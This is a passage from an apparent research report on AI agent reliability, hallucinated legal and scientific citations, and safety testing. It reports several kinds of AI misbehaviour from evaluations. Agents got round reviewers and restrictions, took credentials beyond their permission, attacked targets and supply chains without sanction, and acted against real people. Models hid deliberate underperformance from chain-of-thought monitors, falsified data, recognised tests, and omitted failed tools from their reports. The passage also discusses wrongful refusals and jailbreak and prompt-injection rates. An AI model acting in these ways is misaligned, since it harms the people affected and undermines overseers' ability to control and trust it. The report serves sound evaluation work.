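Together, the studies suggest that newer agents complete more of the tasks they are capable of, especially when they can check their work, but still fail unpredictably on tasks near the limit of their ability. On open-ended tasks, they are also little better than older agents at recognising which attempts have failed.

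### Task length at two success rates

Another way to measure progress is by how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below a given level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tracks this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and bases their lengths mostly on how long skilled people took to complete them. It runs each model six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.

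The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it falls to 80%. Both measure difficulty by how long a task takes people. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's expanded set of tasks, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three to four months. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, so the exact growth rate is less certain than the upward trend.

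According to METR, the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, and its successor doubles both. The successor completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, a rate the older model reached only on half-hour tasks. But someone who moves from two-hour tasks to four-hour ones will still see half of them fail.

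Agents have therefore become more dependable at tasks of a given difficulty, but the gap between the tasks they can sometimes do and those they can usually do has grown in absolute terms, from an hour and a half to three hours in the example.

The strongest models are now hard to measure on this scale. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it should remain measurable for longer.

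An 80% success rate is still too low for much unsupervised work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If design errors made 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it is extrapolating from the two levels it has measured.

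### How small errors add up

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each step, and each step is independent of the others. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the chance of an error at each step falls to 0.1%, the chance of completing the task rises to about 90%. A small improvement in each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing a long task. By the same reasoning, the first agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22, so its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon.

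This calculation assumes that every task of the same length is equally risky, which doesn't fit the results for GPT-5. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on every run of tasks around that length, six runs would produce a mixture of successes and failures on about 97% of them. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on only the remaining third. Its failures depended heavily on the task, and much less on luck during the run than the calculation implies.

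Agents can also correct their mistakes. If the agent above noticed and repaired 90% of its errors before they did lasting damage, its effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% per step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons primarily to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An agent may therefore become much better at long tasks without making far fewer errors per step.

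Agents can also become more likely to make errors as a task goes on. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which web-browsing agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history of interaction. The agents still had the information they needed, and most of the decline came from them losing track of the original goal and repeating unproductive actions.

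Errors may also make further errors more likely. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), Lee examined about 7,000 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use everyday and professional software. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Across the combinations of model and task, 12.5% always ended in success, 65% always ended in failure, and 22.5% had mixed results. So about 64% of the combinations with at least one success also included a failure.

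Lee looked for what separated the successes from the failures. For each task, he defined a usual solution path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out models from the same family as the one he was examining. He then compared each run with that path:

adherence = tools in both the run and the path / tools in either

A run that uses three of the path's four tools plus one other has an adherence of 3/5, or 0.6. When a model succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, its successful runs averaged 0.06 higher in adherence than its failed ones. Lee estimates that this difference corresponds to a success rate about 5 percentage points higher.

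Adherence did not clearly differ between the runs during the first half, but the difference grew gradually and was largest at the end. After an agent used a tool outside the usual path, its next tool was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too than after a tool on the path. This effect was somewhat weaker in runs that eventually succeeded, which suggests that some of those agents recovered.

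Clustering of this kind makes error-free runs more common. If errors occur on 1% of steps but arrive in groups of three, a group begins about once every 300 steps, and roughly 70% of 100-step runs will contain no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent. But a run that does go wrong contains several errors in a row, which may be harder to repair than one.

However, an agent that leaves the usual path may have found another valid solution. Failure may also partly cause the difference at the end of a run, since an agent that gives up before the last stage won't use the tools for that stage. Lee found a similar difference after adjusting for the length of each run, but failing runs might differ in other ways too. He acknowledges that something he didn't measure could have caused both the drift and the failures.

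Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. He proposes testing this by splitting each run into two copies at that point, letting one continue and redirecting the other towards the usual path.

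## Fabrication in courts, reports and everyday use

Nobody checks every answer that models give outside the lab, so most evidence about everyday hallucination consists of errors that somebody caught. Courts have the most complete record of these errors because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up each citation and judges put their findings in writing.

### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of these decisions from around the world. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few judgment calls. Most entries involve fake citations.

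The total rose quickly. *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025) reported 99 cases in May 2025. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reported 690 by 16 December. Charlotin listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 as of 23 November 2026.

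*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a Louisiana lawyer used Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of a personal injury trial. A law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven other quotations from earlier rulings that either didn't appear in those rulings or misrepresented them. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," Edwards wrote. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion, so at least some of the argument was sound despite the faulty quotations.

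The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, had made a similar mistake in 2023. They cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the fakes instead of correcting them. In both cases the lawyers relied on a model to repair or support its own fabrications, which a search of a legal database would have exposed.

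Courts often have to infer that AI was responsible. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025) quotes a California appeal court's reasoning about a lawyer who blamed four false citations on clerical error. A clerical error might change a digit or two, but these citations were completely different from those of the real cases with the same names. The real cases also didn't support his points, so he could hardly have meant to cite them. The lawyer admitted using AI "in some fashion" for one of the two documents, and the court didn't believe that the false citations were clerical errors.

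Other errors are harder to classify. When music publishers sued Anthropic, the company's law firm filed an expert's statement in which Claude had got a cited paper's title and authors wrong. The firm called this an honest citation mistake, not a fabrication, Hiltzik reports. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents. LawDistrict classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real ones and 20% as false quotations. A search for the case name would catch an invented case, but someone has to read the decision to catch the other two kinds of error.

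### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

The number of cases in the database depends on three things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing invented material × share of those that a court notes and Charlotin finds

The model's error rate affects only the second factor, which also depends on whether anyone checked the filing. The hypothetical figures below show how the number of recorded cases can rise while models improve.

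| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share containing invented material | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings containing invented material | 200 | 500 |
| Share of those that reach the database | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 100 |

Recorded cases increase fivefold, although a filing written with AI is only a quarter as likely to contain invented material.

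The first factor has certainly grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) they examined from Santa Clara County, California, for 2026, up from near zero in 2022.

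That estimate needed calibration because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore used filings from Charlotin's database as examples of AI writing and filings from before ChatGPT as examples of human writing, then estimated how many new complaints resembled the first group more than the second. This method roughly estimates how many filings involve AI, but not how many of those contain an error.

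The third factor is unknown. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) adds that judges don't mention every fake they spot, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in searchable databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts about 720 federal cases in Charlotin's data and only about 340 from state courts, probably mainly because state rulings are harder to find.

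Inclusion rules also affect the total. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Matthew Lee, 2026) lists 100 British entries, including suspected and disputed errors. Lee classifies 64% as coming from people without a lawyer, but warns that this doesn't establish who makes errors more often. In the United States the figure is about 60%. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, points out that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or low-cost AI tools. The court records may therefore reflect cheap or older models more than the best ones available.

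The same gap in the evidence weakens attempts to play the problem down. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) raises the possibility that the 719 cases then known were a tiny fraction of American litigation. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But most lawsuits may have involved no AI, so a small share of all lawsuits could still be a large share of those in which someone relied on a chatbot for legal research.

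Charlotin's quarterly count of recorded cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. This fall is more informative than a rise would be, because growing use should push the number up. He largely credits better models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully as sanctions become better known, or judges may have stopped mentioning a familiar problem.

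Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years, but the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, he must have added many of the other 254 after the year ended. The counts for recent quarters could grow in the same way, especially the current quarter's.

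### Invented references in research and paid reports

Researchers can measure fabrication better in scientific papers, because they can check every reference in a large archive instead of waiting for someone to complain. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues classed a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four major databases. Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 failed this test, or about one in 24,000.

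The rate of fabricated references stayed at about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. It started climbing in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles, which doctors use to write clinical guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked were fabricated, and all 18 closely matched the paper's narrow subject.

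Unlike the court database, this audit gives a rate, but the rate is out of all papers, whether or not their authors used AI. It shows that readers are now more likely to encounter a fake reference, but not that models invent references more often. Topaz and his colleagues suspect language models but don't rule out other causes, such as changes in indexing or more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers). Papers also take roughly 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of mid-2025 or earlier. The rise is therefore compatible with Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely invent references.

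Another study suggests a much larger problem. Science and Culture's *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI* (2026) reports the study's estimate of 146,900 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, across four repositories of papers. This needn't conflict with the *Lancet* audit. The four repositories include PubMed Central, the archive in that audit, but also arXiv and SSRN, where authors post papers before any peer review, and the figure is an estimate of the total.

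Peer review doesn't reliably catch these references. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz says that an AI tool he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted a fake citation. It got through several layers of review before an editor noticed it. The Decoder mentions an analysis of papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that fabricated citations had also got past reviewers there, even though they study these models for a living.

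Consultants can miss fabrications too. In 2025, the accounting firm Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department. According to Cole in the newsletter *Classroom edition 4 why do AI models hallucinate*, the report misspelled a Federal Court judge's name, attributed invented quotations to her and cited academic papers that don't exist. A high price doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the references, though one case can't show how many other reports contain such errors.

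### False search summaries and the people who read them

Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries generated by a language model, appear above ordinary search results. They reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot and who, unlike lawyers and researchers, may have no professional duty to check their sources.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). Two publishers had sued. According to the judgment, the summaries claimed, among other things, that one of them lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid and often changed its name to avoid being identified. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the system had confused the publishers with other companies that did have a bad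 reputation. None of the pages it linked to connected the publishers with those companies. Fan and colleagues would class this as a content error.

Vetrugno (2026) explains that German courts have long treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly liable for what they display, because a list of results contains other people's statements. The Munich court decided that an AI Overview is Google's own content, since it evaluates the results in new words and can add claims that none of them contain. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*, the court replied that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

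A Hamburg court had reached a narrower result in September 2025, over invented customer complaints about a business. It also attributed the summary to Google, but etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that it didn't hold the company liable for every error. Google has to act once someone shows that a particular statement is false. That rule helps a business that discovers a false statement about itself, but not a reader who believes the summary and so has no reason to complain.

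Few readers seem to check AI summaries against their sources. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports that about 1% of users click the source links in AI summaries, and that one study found about 9% of AI Overviews to be wrong. If readers open a source for one summary in a hundred, and do so no more often when the summary is wrong, they would check about one of the 90 wrong summaries in every 1,000. They could catch more errors than that, because some would recognise an error without clicking or see a contradictory result further down the page.

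Anthropic surveyed over 80,000 people, and unreliability was the concern they cited most often (Huang and colleagues, 2026). Their answers show that the problem matters to users but don't measure how often it occurs, because someone who has noticed a few errors may worry more than someone who has believed many.

Developers could supply much of the missing evidence by checking the answers in a random sample of all their users' conversations. OpenAI came close to this when it compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 and found that the newer model gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and outsiders can't repeat it on the same private conversations.

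Even if the 78% figure is right, the total number of bad answers could have grown. The newer model would give 22 bad answers where its predecessor gave 100, so people would get more bad answers than before if they asked it more than about four and a half times as many questions.

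## How well safety training holds when it is measured

Unlike invented citations, harmful answers seldom leave a public trail, so most evidence about safety training comes from tests that developers run before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the company's flagship model, released on 3 September, and for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these tests run the model without the finished product's filters, so they measure training more directly than an outsider usually can.

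### Harmful requests and harmless ones

OpenAI tested its models on severe biology requests, dual-use requests (which have both peaceful and dangerous applications) and benign ones. The table gives the models' scores out of 1 when tested without outside filters.

| Model | Safe replies, severe requests | Safe replies, dual-use requests | No wrongful refusal, benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
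| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

If these scores are shares of replies, unsafe replies to severe requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, while wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The increase in refusals matters too, because harmless questions far outnumber dangerous ones. If users sent 1,000 benign biology questions for every severe one and these rates held, Astra would wrongly refuse about 200 more benign questions for each unsafe reply it avoided. That may be a good trade when the unsafe reply could help someone spread a disease, but it would be a poor one for most subjects.

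The three models don't show a steady trend. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused far fewer benign questions than GPT-5.5 did, but its replies to dangerous questions were slightly less safe. Over a wider range of subjects, OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. But on real cybersecurity conversations, Astra's average safety score was 0.970, down from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

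SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a test with safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Both rates changed in the same direction as in OpenAI's biology test, but Astra's refusal rate was much lower than in that test, even though the version SecureBio tested had extra protection. SecureBio probably draws the line between acceptable and dangerous requests differently.

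### Resistance to deliberate attacks

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI used other models to write prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models, then gave the same prompts to every model tested. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused, again without outside filters.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
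| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

On high-risk biology, the attack success rate fell from 94.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.7% for Astra. The choice of prompts exaggerates this gap. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on a random 10% of attacks. If testers keep only the attacks that succeeded against the first model, the success rate on those attacks will be 100% for the first model and about 10% for the second. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' scores on these prompts don't represent their performance in real use.

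Astra might also have learned to recognise particular attacks from its training. To check, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts overall, so even if every failure came from the unfamiliar half, it refused about 94.6% of that half. By the same reasoning, it refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar cybersecurity prompts. The training therefore carried over to an unfamiliar attacker, though that attacker may resemble the ones Astra trained against because the same company built it.

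Real attackers can also keep trying. This matters especially for prompt injection, in which a web page or email that an agent reads contains a malicious instruction. In OpenAI's own test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, an eighteenfold drop in the failure rate. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would succeed at least once about 44% of the time against Sol and 3% of the time against Astra.

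Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the success rate over 15 attempts directly. The estimated rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards on. This outside test confirms that Astra improved on Sol, but by a factor of about three, and Astra's remaining risk is higher than OpenAI's rate would suggest.

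Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how much effort it takes to defeat safeguards across the industry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests since November 2023. Its testers search for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on many prohibited requests. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

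AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The level of protection also varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 40-fold increase therefore can't be generalized to every model or every kind of misuse. Much of it may also come from filters, since AISI tested whole systems rather than models alone.

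The hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak protect a model less if a program can do the searching. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also ran automated searches when testing Astra, and they found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks. One part of this testing used the equivalent of a single A100 chip running for about 23 years. OpenAI then added defences against the jailbreaks it had found. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but the company considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning.

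### What an attack success rate leaves out

A jailbreak can make a model comply with a harmful request without making its answer useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried an attack whose inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, and got a reply that sounded compliant but contained little useful information. They also found that jailbreaks that defeat a model's refusals tend to reduce its abilities. Some successful attacks may therefore make a model hallucinate confident instructions that wouldn't work.

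OpenAI's outside testers account for this by checking how much ability a model retains under a jailbreak. SecureBio has also pointed out that replies that aren't refusals can differ substantially in risk. So the 17.1% of requests that Astra did not refuse in its test is not the share that received dangerous help.

Graders also make mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. If *p* is the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

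measured rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| True rate of harmful replies | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 0.2% | 5.2% |

If a model's rate of unsafe replies fell tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, this grader would show an improvement of less than a quarter. At such low rates, nearly all of the flagged replies are false alarms, so someone has to read them. When OpenAI's grader flagged one run of Astra for attacking a target outside its task, a manual review cleared the run. A grader can also miss a dangerous detail in a technical reply that reads like a refusal.

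### Filters, instructions and access limits

OpenAI adds several safeguards around the model in the finished product. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks prohibited replies. For riskier uses, another classifier reads the model's activations while the model writes, much as researchers' probes do to detect hallucinations. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts.

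Access limits can change a product's behaviour more than a new generation of model does. With standard settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a security flaw is real. In a configuration for approved cybersecurity defenders, it completed 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% and 90%, respectively. These results depend on who is asking and what OpenAI has allowed them to do, so someone who saw only the 2.4% figure might wrongly conclude that training had made Astra refuse nearly all such requests.

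Written instructions can also partly substitute for training. OpenAI put agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, then counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks. It ran the test with and without a policy telling the agent when to ask the user for approval.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
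| With the approval policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, the rate of bad outcomes fell by a factor of more than five between the two models. With the policy in place, as it normally is for users, the rate fell by a factor of less than three, because the policy had already prevented more than half of the older model's failures. In this case, training improved more than the product did. The reverse happens when a company puts a better filter in front of an unchanged model, which lowers the attack success rate without making the training more reliable.

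Monitoring can become less reliable while the model's measured behaviour improves. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI told its models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. Astra is much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought.

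Monitors that also see a model's actions catch much more. When OpenAI planted a target and told Astra to attack it, one such monitor caught every successful attack. But seeing the actions helps little when the only sign of misbehaviour is a wrong answer, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes on the knowledge test. Monitors for customers' agents also run alongside the agents' work, so an agent may do damage before the monitor stops it.

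### Refusals after further training

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Many companies fine-tune models on their own data for particular tasks. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless data could weaken their refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

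Mahmoud and colleagues describe several later studies with the same result. They attribute this result to an overlap they found between the attention heads involved in truthfulness and those involved in refusal. Fine-tuning on a harmless task may adjust the shared heads and weaken refusal as a side effect.

The consequences depend on who runs the model. A developer that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers can keep its filters in place and test the new version before release. Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it and run it without any filter. Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, so that a model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if its refusals are weakened. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well and selectively in open models of proteins, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Those models don't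 generate ordinary language, so the result is only weak evidence about chatbots.

### Staying within permissions

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from misuse, because an agent may cause harm even when no user is malicious. Safety training can include both a rule against helping with cyberattacks and a rule against going beyond the task, but an agent can follow one and break the other.

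Four OpenAI tests of agent behavior show large improvements. In the first two, testers check whether an agent tries to get around a block or warning. In the third, they give the agent a very difficult cybersecurity problem and plant an easier target outside the task. In the fourth, the agent finds a message board with instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. OpenAI ran the first three tests without the external safeguards that would normally apply.

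| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a reviewer's decision | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed the message board's instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them. To get closer to ordinary work, OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious violations in 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. In one of Astra's tasks, the user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages without permission. Astra was also flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

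Honesty about failed tools also improved. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final replies, and Astra in 1.6%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit such failures a year earlier. The tests differ, so the figures don't prove that this training faded, but they show that a developer can work on a fault in one model and still find it at a high rate in a later one.

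### When the newer model does worse

AISI's results conflict with the trend in OpenAI's. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tests simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so the agent could not reach real systems.

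Astra's greater skill may be part of the reason, because a more capable model may find attacks that a weaker one would miss. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore become more dangerous as its abilities grow, even if its willingness to exceed its permissions stays the same.

The wording of the permissions also made a large difference. In earlier AISI results that OpenAI published, Astra took part in this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI describes a similar weakness in coding agents, which tend to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has unambiguously forbidden it. Users can't list every forbidden action in advance, so an agent that needs such a list won't reliably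 stay within its permissions.

Astra seems to exceed its permitted scope even when it has considered what that scope is. In a sample of runs that were more likely to produce violations, it always considered what was in scope in its chain of thought. It often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). Zhao and colleagues similarly found that small models could represent a request as harmful and still comply.

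Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI has not settled whether this is the case, but it notes that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

AISI had such an incident itself when it compared seven models over 122 runs with access to the real internet. Some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Willison, most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and several involved GPT-5.6 Sol. He found the incidents unsurprising because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. That is a fair criticism of the test's security, but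 it also means the models' training alone didn't prevent the incidents.

Awareness of being tested also makes good results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at one reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

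In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, serious violations fell slightly more among tasks where neither model mentioned a test. This helps answer the objection that models behave better when they recognize a test, but a model may recognize one without writing that down. OpenAI also relied on the chain of thought to identify violations, and Astra's chain of thought tends to reveal less. Some of the drop may therefore be violations that OpenAI missed.

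Agents also seem to violate their permissions more often in longer work. On 29 September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. It tested them on chains of related tasks in which the permissions changed, often without notice. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of seven-task chains and 19.7% of twelve-task chains, and none were severe. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve, so the risk per task may rise as the work continues.

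## What persistent hallucination does and does not imply about safety training

Several writers treat hallucination as a failure of alignment. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that they reveal "both a limitation and a misalignment". In its example, a model is drafting a legal brief for a user who needs real cases, but training rewards text that resembles a lawyer's, and an invented precedent resembles that more closely than an admission of ignorance does. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* also calls hallucination "a story about alignment", because training rewards guessing, which isn't what users want.

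Some critics are more pessimistic. In *LLMs*, Gary Marcus (2025) calls language models "dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous" and asks whether anyone will ever be able to control them. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* calls alignment "not a feasible safety goal".

Others accept that models have everyday faults but don't infer graver ones from them. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt complains that models exaggerate their work, but he doesn't think they are deliberately sabotaging it. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter thinks it very unlikely that current models are scheming (secretly working towards their own goals).

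The argument from hallucination to safety training has five steps:

1. Developers want to eliminate hallucinations.
2. Hallucinations are common, visible and fairly cheap to measure.
3. Years of training have reduced them without eliminating them.
4. Unsafe behaviour is rarer and harder to measure, and some users deliberately try to cause it.
5. Safety training therefore deserves less trust than its average scores suggest.

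The argument also assumes that the two faults are about equally hard to train away. If hallucination is harder to remove for reasons that don't apply to harmful requests, its persistence is weak evidence about safety training.

### Whether the steps hold

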